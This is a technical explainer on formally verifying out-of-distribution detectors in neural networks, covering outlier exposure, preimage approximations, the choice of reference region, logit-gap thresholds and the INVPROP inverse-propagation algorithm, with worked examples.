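# Verifying out-of-distribution detectors: what can be proved about where they are confident

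## What an out-of-distribution detector does, and what a proof about it would add

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the source of a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs that do come from that source are called in-distribution (ID). Detection is needed because an ordinary classifier cannot decline to answer. A network trained to tell European traffic signs apart will put a Chinese sign into one of its European classes, perhaps with a probability close to 1. This example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review for safety engineers in which detection is used to notice when a machine has left the conditions under which its makers argued it was safe. Hodge and colleagues recommend that, before deployment, independent testers probe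 the model's limits with samples and add formal tests where possible. For a detector, the question is whether anyone can prove, for a trained network and a whole region of inputs, that confidence is high only near the training data.

### The classifier and its scores

A neural classifier takes a list of numbers x (for an image, the brightness of each pixel) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of offsets. Between these linear steps stands a simple non-linear function, very often the ReLU, or rectified linear unit: max(0, t), which lets a positive number through and replaces a negative one by zero. The last layer produces one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns logits z₁, …, z_k into probabilities:

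P(class c | x) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k)).

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 5 and 3 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 2 and 0. The probabilities always sum to 1, so an input that resembles neither class still has all its probability split between the two.

A detector adds a score S(x) and a threshold τ to a classifier. It usually accepts an input as in-distribution (ID) if S(x) ≥ τ and rejects it otherwise, as in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026). A rejection may trigger a warning or bring in a human. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, because a classifier should be less confident on out-of-distribution inputs. This is only partly true. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) tested this score on CIFAR-10, a standard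 collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. A threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the out-of-distribution images also rejected 34.9% of the CIFAR-10 images.

### Outlier exposure and the extra logit

Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed outlier exposure, which trains the network on outliers as well as labelled ID data. The method adds a second term to the usual loss on the ID data. This term is computed on a large auxiliary set of outliers and pushes the softmax output towards equal probability for every class. On CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5% when tested with outliers from different sources than the training outliers.

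A variant of outlier exposure gives out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs their own class. The network gets one more output, the OOD logit, and training labels every outlier with that class. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) train this class with a weighted sum of two ordinary classification losses, one on the real classes and one on the outliers. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), whose method in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* is the main one for proofs over whole regions, also use an OOD logit. They call the training outlier exposure, although the original method added no output to the network.

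It is unsettled whether the extra class detects OOD inputs better. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a "reject class" and found it less competitive than their own version. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) reports near-perfect separation of ID and OOD inputs by the logit of an abstention class, but notes a theoretical concern that one class has only one weight vector and might catch only the outliers that line up with it. The extra logit is also attractive for proofs, because "the detector accepts this input" becomes a comparison between the network's outputs, which translates into linear inequalities that verification tools handle well.

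Take two real classes with logits y₀ and y₁, and let y₂ be the OOD logit. The logit gap is

max(y₀, y₁) − y₂.

A positive gap means some real class has a higher logit than the foreign class. The ID confidence is the summed softmax probability of the two real classes. With the foreign class listed last, logits of (3, 1, 0) give a gap of 3 and an ID confidence of 0.96, while logits of (1, 0, 3) give a gap of −2 and an ID confidence of 0.16. The two measures broadly agree, but converting a threshold on one into a threshold on the other requires care.

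The quality of such a detector depends heavily on the outliers it was trained on. Kotha and colleagues work in two dimensions, with two clusters of training points, and make outliers by drawing points at random from the whole input space and discarding any that fall too close to a training point. This covers the surroundings of the data fairly evenly. Nobody can cover the space of images that way, and simpler substitutes have worked poorly. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything new. More varied outliers helped up to a point. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, exposure to 30 foreign classes instead of ten raised the average area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of detection quality, from 78.5% to 85.1%, but further classes added almost nothing. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026),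 which compares methods on plant diseases, treats an explicit OOD class as a rough upper bound on what one could achieve if the foreign distribution were known and labelled at training time, which it seldom is in practice.

### What a test set leaves open

The standard way to evaluate a detector is to run it on collections of known outliers and count the mistakes. Kotha and colleagues point out that this yields no verified guarantee. Ten thousand outliers without an error are good evidence about how often the detector will err on more outliers from the same source, but they don't prove anything about a particular input outside the sample or about outliers from another source. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels, so any test set contains only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^7398 possible images.

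An out-of-distribution detector can pass a test on sampled points and still fail on points close to them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on batches in which half the images were noise, and trained it to give all ten classes equal confidence on the noise. On fresh noise of the same kind, the mean of the largest class probability was 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes, and this score separated noise from photographs perfectly. They then altered the noise images in 200 small steps, each chosen to raise the confidence, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean confidence rose to 0.985, although the altered images still looked like noise.

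The same training worked much better on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the mean confidence after the search was 0.102. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that no high-confidence input exists, because a search that climbs step by step can miss one. Detectors also remain weak when the outliers are realistic and the changes smaller. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, allowed changes of 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10 and found that nearly all the defences they examined did worse than guessing. Four years later, Stoica and colleagues still describe state-of-the-art detectors as highly susceptible.

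### Forward and inverse verification

Formal verification aims to prove that the output f(x) has property P for every input x in a set A, not just for a sample of inputs. The set usually contains infinitely many points, so a verifier cannot try them one at a time. Instead, it propagates the whole set through the network and computes bounds on the output that hold for every point in the set.

A toy network that Kotha and colleagues use has a single input x between −2 and 2 and the output

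f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, x + 1).

The first term lies between 0 and 2. Since x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, the second term lies between 0 and 3, so the output lies between 0 and 5. This bound holds for every real number in the interval, including the ones nobody tests. Asking which outputs a given set of inputs can produce is a forward question, and most work on neural network verification is of this type. A typical proof shows that the predicted class stays the same for all images within a small distance of a given photograph.

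The inverse question is which inputs can produce a given range of outputs, here 1 to 1.02. If x is negative, the first term is zero and the second is below 1, so the output is too small. If x is zero or more, the output is 2x + 1, which stays within 1.02 as long as x is at most 0.01. The answer is therefore the interval from 0 to 0.01.

The forward problem minimises a linear function of the output, c·f(x), over all x in a given input set. The inverse problem minimises a linear function of the input, c·x, over all x in the domain whose output f(x) falls in a given output set. Each solution of the inverse problem gives a limit on how far those inputs extend along c, and solutions for several choices of c together bound the region that contains them.

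The inverse question is the natural one for a detector. Let the output set consist of all logit vectors whose gap reaches the chosen threshold. The inputs that produce these vectors form the high-confidence set, which is everything in the domain that the detector would accept. A complete answer to the inverse question contains every confident mistake, whereas a tester has to guess where such mistakes might lie. The next step is to compare the high-confidence set with an explicitly defined region that stands for "near the training data", and choosing that region is a separate problem.

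### Preimages, and approximations that cannot lie

The set that the inverse question asks for is the preimage. For a network f, an input domain X and an output set Y it is

{x in X : f(x) in Y},

and *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), a work on controlled physical systems, gives the same definition, so the concept is in no way special to OOD detection. In the toy network one can read the preimage off by hand. In general one cannot. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) cites a proof that exact enumeration is #P-hard, which puts it at least as high on the scale of difficulty as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Researchers therefore settle for approximations and insist on knowing in which direction these err.

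The preimage here is the set of inputs to which the detector gives high confidence, and its boundary can be irregular. An over-approximation contains the whole preimage and some other inputs, so every input outside the over-approximation provably gets low confidence. An under-approximation contains part of the preimage and nothing else, so every input inside it provably gets high confidence. For inputs inside the over-approximation but outside the under-approximation, it is not yet known which they get.

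An over-approximation is sound if it contains the whole preimage, and an under-approximation is sound if it contains only points in the preimage. For the toy preimage, the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is a sound over-approximation and the interval from 0.002 to 0.008 is a sound under-approximation, while the interval from 0.005 to 1 is neither. It is hard to make an approximation both sound and tight, but easy to make one that is only sound. The whole domain is a sound over-approximation of every preimage, and the empty set is a sound under-approximation, but neither gives any information about the preimage.

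Some methods deliberately relax soundness. The 2025 work on compact preimage bounds uses random samples to estimate which input regions produce the desired output. It guarantees, with high probability, that nearly all inputs in these regions produce that output and that the regions cover most of the inputs that do. This may be good enough for many purposes, but it permits exceptions. The work on safety certificates uses probabilistic enumeration of the preimage to guide training, and a separate formal verification to provide the final guarantee.

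### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Papers on this subject often say that a good detector is calibrated, a word with two easily confused meanings. In the statistical sense, a calibrated model's stated confidence matches observed frequency, so an event given a probability of 30% happens 30% of the time, as Hendrycks and colleagues explain. In the regional sense, a detector is calibrated if its confidence is high near the training data and low away from it. Kotha and colleagues use the regional sense when they call their two-cluster detector calibrated, since its ID confidence rises towards the centres of the clusters.

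A detector can have either property without the other. Its stated confidence can match the observed frequencies perfectly on the inputs it receives and still be high in a region where none of those inputs fall, because an empty region doesn't affect the frequencies. Conversely, a detector might report 90% confidence throughout the neighbourhood of the data when 99.9% of the inputs there are genuine, so that its confidence is high in the right places but too low. The frequencies also depend on the mix of inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues tested detection with one foreign example for every five genuine ones, and with a different mix the same stated confidence would correspond to a different share of correct answers. The high-confidence set would stay the same, since it depends only on the network, the domain and the threshold.

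Rashid and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that the usual fixes for statistical miscalibration, such as smoothing the softmax output, do not cure overconfidence on out-of-distribution inputs. Proofs over whole regions concern calibration in the regional sense, meaning where in the input space a detector can be confident. They do not establish how often it will be right.

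## Writing the property down: the region, the threshold and the direction of the claim

To prove that a detector is confident only near its training data, one has to turn that phrase into a statement about sets. Write H for the high-confidence set and R for the reference region, an explicitly written set of inputs that stands for "in-distribution". Two separate claims are then possible:

- Claim A: every high-confidence input lies in the reference region, H ⊆ R.
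- Claim B: every input in the reference region gets high confidence, R ⊆ H.

Claim A rules out confident mistakes away from the data, and claim B rules out false alarms near it. Neither implies the other. A detector that rejects every input is useless, but it satisfies claim A because its high-confidence set is empty and the empty set lies inside every region. A detector that accepts every input is equally useless, but it satisfies claim B.

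### What each claim needs as proof

To prove claim A, it is enough to show that an over-approximation O of the high-confidence set H lies inside R, since O contains H. An under-approximation U cannot prove claim A, because H may contain points outside U. It can prove claim B, because if R lies inside U, every input in R gets high confidence.

Suppose inputs lie on a line, R = [−1, 1], and the true H is [−0.8, 0.9]. Claim A is true, and the over-approximation [−0.95, 1] proves it. The looser over-approximation [−1.2, 1.1] neither proves nor refutes it, because someone who knows only this interval cannot tell whether the detector is confident at 1.05 or the bound is just loose. Claim B is false, and the single input 0.95 refutes it. Refuting claim A would take a high-confidence input outside R, which an under-approximation extending beyond R would provide but an over-approximation never can.

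Claim B can also be proved in the forward direction. Since R is a known set of inputs, a verifier can propagate it through the network and show that the lowest score on R reaches the threshold. One could try the same for claim A by propagating everything outside R and showing that the highest score there stays below the threshold. If R is a box in d dimensions, the rest of a box-shaped domain splits into at most 2d boxes. But these boxes are very large, and Kotha and colleagues point out that ordinary bounds are almost vacuous when inputs only have to be valid. Claim A therefore leads to the inverse problem.

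Both claims can hold for a single region only if H equals R exactly, which we cannot expect of a trained network. A workable specification therefore uses a core region where confidence must be high and a larger region outside which it must be low. Between the two, the detector's confidence may be high or low. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, make a similar allowance for a different property, that inputs close to each other get the same class. Only a degenerate network that gives every input the same label could satisfy this property over a whole input space, because inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close. They therefore require it only where the confidence exceeds a threshold.

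Raising the threshold shrinks H, which makes claim A easier to satisfy and claim B harder. A proof of claim A at a confidence threshold of 99% and a proof of claim B at 50% therefore do not prove both claims at any single threshold.

### A distribution is not a region

A probability distribution gives some inputs more weight than others, so someone has to choose which inputs the region includes. The normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so a region defined as "all inputs that the source could produce" would be the whole space, and claim A would hold for every detector. The proof cannot show whether the region's boundary is in the right place.

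Hodge and colleagues distinguish three sets that could define such a line: everything a system might encounter, the operational design domain (the conditions under which its makers argue that it is safe), and the part of that domain that the model has learned. A rare traffic sign with only a few training images may belong to the design domain but lie outside what the model has learned. If R is the design domain, claim A allows confidence on this sign and claim B requires it. If R is the learned part, claim A requires low confidence on the sign. Both choices of R are reasonable, but the choice can determine whether a detector satisfies the claims.

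Whoever writes the property must also decide whether the reference region includes familiar things that look different. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish semantic shift, where a new class appears, from covariate shift, where the labels stay the same but the inputs change, as when images come from another hospital. They argue that many users would rather have a model that copes with mild covariate shift than one that flags it. Under claim A, such coping would count as a fault if the reference region were drawn tightly around the training images.

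**Boxes.** The simplest region is a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input number. For a controller that receives positions and speeds, an engineer who knows the machine can write down these limits. Claim A is also simple to check, because a set lies inside a box if its smallest and largest values in each coordinate are within the limits. This takes 2d bounds in d dimensions. Kotha and colleagues expect their method to work best with boxes when d is large and to struggle with shapes such as spheres.

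The drawback is that a box can include large areas with no data. If two clusters of data sit in opposite corners of a square, the smallest box around both is the whole square, so claim A would permit confidence in the two empty corners too. A box is close to useless for photographs, because almost any pixel can be black in one picture and white in another. The permitted ranges therefore cover nearly the entire domain, and pure noise falls inside them.

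**Points within a distance r of the training data** form a region made up of one ball around each training input. The region follows the shape of the data, so two separate clusters give two separate pieces. It is also close to the distance rule Kotha and colleagues use to select their training outliers. Claim B becomes one forward problem per training input, of the same kind as a robustness proof around a single photograph. Claim A is harder to check because an over-approximation can lie inside the union of the balls without lying inside any single ball. The checker then has to show that the balls together cover it.

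Choosing r is hard for images. Shifting a picture of a fence by one pixel can change a large share of the pixel values without changing the content, so a radius large enough to include the shifted picture also includes a lot of noise. Faults in the data also affect R, because an image that does not belong in the dataset would add a whole ball of unwanted inputs. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) observes that OOD research treats the validation labels of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, as a clean in-distribution reference, while a separate literature documents how often they are wrong.

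**Density level sets.** One can fit a probability density p to the training data and let R be the set of inputs with p(x) ≥ t. For two round clusters in the plane, this gives two ovals, roughly what one would draw by hand. In general, this approach has two difficulties.

A density depends on the coordinates, so the region above a fixed threshold does too. If a brightness x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its density is 1 throughout, and a threshold of 0.6 puts every input in the region. If we record the square of the brightness instead, the density becomes 1/(2x), and the same threshold excludes every input with x above about 0.83, although the source has not changed.

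A point can also have high density without being typical, as Li and colleagues note. Suppose each sample consists of 3,072 independent draws from the standard normal distribution, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image. The density is highest at the origin, but the samples almost always land about 55 units away from it. A level set that contains them is a solid ball, so claim A would allow confidence throughout the ball's interior, where samples practically never fall.

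Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, report that density thresholds have failed in deep-learning settings, and argue that a likelihood ratio is the principled method. Li and colleagues likewise argue that the relevant quantity is p(x | OOD)/p(x), where p is the ID density. In their example, ID data come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD data from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The density model that best separates the two is centred infinitely far to the left, rather than on 0, because it then ranks inputs from left to right.

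This argument is sound for detecting a given kind of outlier, but the ratio is a poor basis for a reference region. In the example the ratio is exp(2x − 2), which is tiny at x = −10, so a region built on it would contain −10, an input that neither source produces in practice. Claim A is meant to cover such inputs without assuming any particular source of outliers.

**The output range of a generative model.** A generative model G turns a short list of numbers z, the latent code, into an input such as an image. R can be the set of all outputs G(z) for z in some box Z. This suits claim B well, because joining G to the detector gives one larger network from z to the logits, and bounding its score over Z is an ordinary forward problem for the verifier. If G ends in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, a verifier for ReLU networks needs an extra method to handle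 it. In a chapter on certified robustness against real-world distribution shifts, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) approximates S-shaped functions by straight pieces and refines the approximation.

Claim A almost always fails for such a region because the region has no volume. A generator with 100 latent numbers produces a surface of at most 100 dimensions in the 3,072-dimensional space of images. The detector's score varies continuously, so any input that scores above the threshold is surrounded by a small ball of inputs that also score above it. This ball has volume, so H cannot fit inside R. Thickening R to include every input within a distance r of a generated one fixes this, but again requires choosing a radius. Claim B is limited by the generator's coverage. If G never produces the rare traffic sign, a proof over its outputs does not cover that sign.

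### Whether logits and features answer the right question

The other part of the property is the score, and Li and colleagues object to almost every score in common use. Most detectors compute their score from a classifier's logits or its features, the numbers in the layer just before the logits. A feature-based score measures whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, and a logit-based score measures whether the classifier is uncertain which label applies. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck if the features it learned for trucks happen to match some of the dog's.

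Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features lie from the nearest class centre relative to the spread of the data, had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random ID input above a random OOD one, so random guessing gives 0.5. With logit-based scores on 14 ImageNet models, a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted more than 60% of the outliers on average.

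They also tried to measure how much of this error any score computed from the same features would share, by training a linear classifier on ID and OOD features together, an advantage that ordinary detectors don't have. Even with features from the largest model, pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier had an error of over 5% on a difficult set of outliers. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but the experiment doesn't show this, because a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

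Other work partly supports this. *CORE* (2026) explains the weakness of logits algebraically. Logits equal Wz, where z is the feature vector and W the last weight matrix, so any part of z that W sends to zero does not affect them. *CORE* therefore adds a second score computed from that part. Li and colleagues doubt such remedies because the combined scores they tested did not consistently beat the simple ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of one network under 21 detection methods and found that as classification accuracy rises, detection first improves and then gets worse. This fits the view that the two tasks differ, although the pattern varied a good deal between methods.

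*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes its finding as complementary to the objection. One widely used benchmark mistakenly included a class from the training data among its outliers, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Some measured failures are therefore due to errors in the benchmark rather than the detector.

The objection is weakest against detectors with an extra class for outliers. Li and colleagues consider an "anything else" class the most natural fix, provided that the training outliers are representative of those the detector will meet later. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It then classified bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. *AP-OOD* (2026), which trains a text detector to separate in-distribution data from auxiliary data, acknowledges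 that representative outliers are hard to find.

The objection matters less for a proof over a whole region, because claim A doesn't assume that the score measures the right thing. If a dog lies outside R and gets high confidence, claim A is false, and no sound verifier will prove it. So if Li and colleagues are right about classifier-based detectors, many attempts to prove claim A should fail rather than produce misleading proofs. This holds only if R is defined independently of the network under test. If R were defined as all inputs whose features in that network lie close to the training features, the dogs would fall inside R along with the cats, and claim A could hold even though the detector confused the two.

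### From a probability to a logit gap

Users tend to state the threshold as a probability, while verifiers for ReLU networks work with logits. Take two real classes with logits y₀ and y₁ and an OOD logit y₂, and require an ID confidence of at least 0.9. Let S = exp(y₀) + exp(y₁). The ID confidence is S/(S + exp(y₂)), and this is at least 0.9 exactly when S ≥ 9·exp(y₂). Taking logarithms gives

log(exp(y₀) + exp(y₁)) − y₂ ≥ log 9 ≈ 2.197.

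The expression on the left resembles the logit gap, except that it has the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, known as log-sum-exp, in place of the maximum. Let m be the larger of y₀ and y₁. Then S is at least exp(m) and at most 2·exp(m), so log-sum-exp lies between m and m + log 2. Two conditions on the gap m − y₂ follow:

- A gap of at least log 9 ≈ 2.197 is sufficient for 90% confidence.
- A gap of at least log 4.5 ≈ 1.504 is necessary for it.

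Proving claim A requires the necessary condition. Every input with 90% confidence has a gap of at least 1.504, so if all inputs with a gap that large lie in R, all inputs with 90% confidence do too. For claim B, the sufficient condition is needed, because a gap of at least 2.197 throughout R guarantees 90% confidence there.

Using the wrong gap threshold makes the proof unsound. Logits of (2, 2, 0) have a gap of 2 but an ID confidence of 0.937, so a proof of claim A that covered only gaps of at least 2.197 would miss this input. Logits of (1.8, −5, 0) have a gap of 1.8 and a confidence of 0.858, so a proof of claim B that used a threshold of 1.504 would wrongly count this output as a success.

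| Required ID confidence | Necessary gap, for claim A | Sufficient gap, for claim B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.504 | 2.197 |
| 0.99 | 3.902 | 4.595 |

A gap of exactly 0 corresponds to an ID confidence between 0.5, when one real class is far behind the other, and 0.667, when the two are level. Kotha and colleagues describe the output set of their two-cluster experiment by a gap of 0 in one place and by 90% confidence in another, which is a much higher threshold.

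With two real classes, the two conditions differ by log 2 ≈ 0.693, but the difference matters mostly when the two classes' logits are close. If one is 3 higher than the other, log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum by only 0.049. The difference grows with the number of real classes k, as log k. With ten classes, the necessary gap for 90% confidence falls to −0.105, so the OOD logit can be the largest while the ten real classes together still hold 90% of the probability. For such a detector, high ID confidence does not require any real class to have a higher logit than the OOD class, and a proof of claim A that assumed it did would be unsound.

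### Turning the maximum into a ReLU layer

The method of Kotha and colleagues expects the output set as a list of linear inequalities that must all hold. The condition max(y₀, y₁) − y₂ ≥ 1.504 does not have this form. It means that y₀ exceeds y₂ by 1.504 or that y₁ does, and a list of joint requirements cannot express an "or". One way out is to run a separate query for each class and take the union of the results. Kotha and colleagues instead build the maximum into the network, using the identity

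max(y₀, y₁) = max(y₀ − y₁, 0) + y₁.

The first term on the right is a ReLU applied to a difference of logits, so an extra layer can compute it. The layer must also pass on y₁ and y₂ unchanged, but a ReLU would replace negative values with zero. One could write y₁ as max(y₁, 0) − max(−y₁, 0), but this adds two ReLUs whose inputs may be positive or negative. The verifier has to relax both, and each relaxation can loosen the final bound.

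Shifting the values before applying the ReLU avoids this. Let M₁ be a lower bound on y₁ over the whole domain. Then y₁ − M₁ is never negative, so the ReLU returns it unchanged, and adding M₁ back restores y₁ exactly. The same works for y₂ with a lower bound M₂. Kotha and colleagues get these bounds from interval propagation, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for each value through the layers. The bounds can be loose, because any valid lower bound is enough to keep the shifted value non-negative.

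The extra layer therefore has three units:

h₁ = max(y₀ − y₁, 0), h₂ = max(y₁ − M₁, 0), h₃ = max(y₂ − M₂, 0),

and the logit gap is the linear expression h₁ + h₂ + M₁ − h₃ − M₂. With logits of (3, 1, 0), M₁ = −4 and M₂ = −6, the units take the values 2, 5 and 6, and the gap comes out as 2 + 5 − 4 − 6 + 6 = 3, as it should. Requiring this expression to be at least 1.504 is a single linear inequality. Only h₁ can need a relaxation, and only if neither class leads on the whole set of inputs under study. With more than two classes one can take maxima in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, at the cost of further layers.

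Claim B is easier in this respect. A counterexample is an input in R for which y₀ and y₁ are both less than y₂ + 2.197. The verifier can search for an input that satisfies both inequalities without encoding the maximum.

### Scores outside the encoding, and proofs about softmax itself

The encoding works for any score that one can assemble from linear pieces. MaxLogit, which is simply the largest logit, is such a score. So is the gap between a class logit and the OOD logit. (*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2025 paper, uses the name LogitGap for something else, a comparison of the largest logit with the remaining ones in a network without an OOD logit.)

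The energy score, which *CORE* defines as the log-sum-exp of all the logits, is a curved function, so it has no exact encoding of this kind. It lies between MaxLogit and MaxLogit + log k for k classes, but with 1,000 classes that range is 6.9 wide. Softmax entropy, the sum of −p·log p over the classes, has no exact encoding of this kind either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) also uses the Euclidean distance from an input's logits to those of its k-th nearest training sample. That distance involves squares, and which sample is the k-th nearest depends on the input. Mahalanobis distance is also quadratic, so distance-based detectors need separate proofs.

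Athavale and colleagues verify softmax confidence directly, without asking the user to convert the threshold. They rewrite the probability of class i as a sigmoid of zᵢ minus the log-sum-exp of the other logits, and then bound the log-sum-exp by a maximum, as above. With n classes,

σ(zᵢ − max − log(n − 1)) ≤ P(class i) ≤ σ(zᵢ − max),

where σ is the sigmoid and max is the largest of the other logits. (The paper prints a plus sign before the logarithm, but its theorem on the error fits only the minus.) They replace the sigmoid by 35 straight segments with an error of at most 0.005, so that Marabou, a verifier for piecewise-linear networks, can handle the result.

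The bounds are exact for two classes, apart from the error in the sigmoid, but they loosen quickly as the number of classes grows. The worst-case difference between them is (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², which is 0.17 for three classes and 0.5 for ten. With ten classes, the bounds may therefore only place an input's confidence somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. For a single fixed threshold, the segments are unnecessary because the sigmoid always increases, so the threshold can be converted to a logit difference, as in the calculation for 0.9, but the looseness from the log-sum-exp remains.

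Athavale and colleagues tested the method on networks of up to 50 neurons trained on four tables of personal data. For a German credit-scoring network, they found pairs of nearby inputs that the network classified differently when the confidence threshold was below 0.7, and proved that there were none when it was above 0.75. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending, they found that changing only a person's recorded ethnicity could change a confident prediction at a threshold of 0.99. They proved that this could not happen at 0.999, a proof that took almost three hours.

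These results cover the entire input space and use confidence as a condition, so they come close to what claim A requires. But they constrain how the class may change between neighbouring inputs, not where the confidence may be high. A network would still pass if it gave one class 99.9% confidence across a vast region that contains no training data.

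## Bounding the high-confidence set from outside: the INVPROP algorithm

Kotha and colleagues presented INVPROP (Inverse Propagation for Neural Network Verification) in 2023. It computes an over-approximation of the high-confidence set, which is needed to prove claim A. It works for any output set that linear inequalities can describe, so it can also be used for collision checks in robotics.

### Half-spaces and directions

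For a direction c, a vector with one entry per input number, let m be the smallest value of c·x over the preimage. Every input in the preimage then satisfies c·x ≥ m, so the preimage lies in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. If the input is a single number, c = 1 gives a lower limit on x and c = −1 gives an upper limit. Several half-spaces together enclose a polygon in two dimensions and a polytope in higher dimensions.

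The exact value of m may be hard to compute, but any smaller number also works, because it gives a larger half-space that still contains the whole preimage. An algorithm that never overestimates m therefore gives a sound over-approximation, even if its estimates are far too low.

In two dimensions, Kotha and colleagues use 40 directions, spaced 9° apart. If the preimage were a disc and all 40 limits were exact, the polygon would have 0.2% more area than the disc, while a box, which uses four directions, would have 27% more. However many directions are used, the polygon can't be smaller than the preimage's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull.

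The output set enters as a list of inequalities Hf(x) + d ≤ 0, with one row of the matrix H and one entry of d for each inequality. For the toy network f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, x + 1) and outputs from 1 to 1.02, the two inequalities are f(x) − 1.02 ≤ 0 and 1 − f(x) ≤ 0. A two-class detector whose extra ReLU layer already computes the maximum needs only one, 1.504 minus the logit gap ≤ 0, at a threshold of 90% confidence. In this notation, the inverse problem for each direction is to

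minimise c·x over all x in the domain X with Hf(x) + d ≤ 0.

### An exact program and its relaxation

The linear layers of the network are linear constraints already, so only the ReLUs cause difficulty. Let t be the input of a hidden unit, a its output, and l and u proved limits with l ≤ t ≤ u. If l ≥ 0 the unit is always on and a = t. If u ≤ 0 it is always off and a = 0. Otherwise the unit is unstable, meaning that the limits leave open whether it is on or off. A switch z that may only be 0 or 1 then describes it exactly:

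a ≥ 0, a ≥ t, a ≤ u·z, a ≤ t − l·(1 − z).

With z = 1 these force a = t, and with z = 0 they force a = 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program whose solution is the true m. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. With k unstable units there are up to 2^k settings of the switches.

Letting z take any value between 0 and 1 makes the program an ordinary linear program, which solvers handle in polynomial time. Eliminating z leaves three inequalities for each unstable unit:

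a ≥ 0, a ≥ t, a ≤ u/(u − l) · (t − l).

In a plot of a against t, these constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which gives the triangle relaxation its name. The true ReLU runs along the two lower edges, so the relaxation still allows every real behaviour of the unit. The minimum therefore cannot rise, and the bound stays sound. The triangle's area is u·|l|/2, so tighter limits on t give a tighter relaxation.

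In the toy network x lies between −2 and 2, so the first unit's input lies in [−2, 2] and the second's in [−1, 3]. The upper edges of the two triangles are 0.5x + 1 and 0.75x + 1.5. Their sum must be at least 1, which gives 1.25x + 2.5 ≥ 1, or x ≥ −1.2. The true limit is x ≥ 0. At x = −1.2 both units actually output 0, but the relaxation allows outputs of 0.4 and 0.6.

Kotha and colleagues decided against using a standard solver for this linear program because INVPROP must also repeatedly compute an upper and a lower limit for every hidden unit, and a separate solver call for each limit would be too slow.

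### Moving the output constraint into the objective

INVPROP instead uses the Lagrangian dual, a standard device in optimisation that replaces a constraint by a weighted term in the objective. Take a vector γ of non-negative weights, one for each output inequality, and minimise

c·x + γ·(Hf(x) + d)

over the entire domain. For any x in the preimage, Hf(x) + d is zero or negative, so the second term can only lower the sum, and the sum is at most c·x. Its minimum over the domain therefore cannot exceed m. This holds for every non-negative γ, including a badly chosen one.

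The remaining problem is a forward one, since f(x) is now in the objective and the only constraint left is that x lies in the domain. It amounts to bounding the output of a slightly larger network, with a skip connection that carries c·x from the input to the output. Existing tools can do this by backward bound propagation, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. The procedure starts at the output, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer's activations. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that bounds it, substitutes the preceding linear layer, and repeats this until only the inputs remain in the expression.

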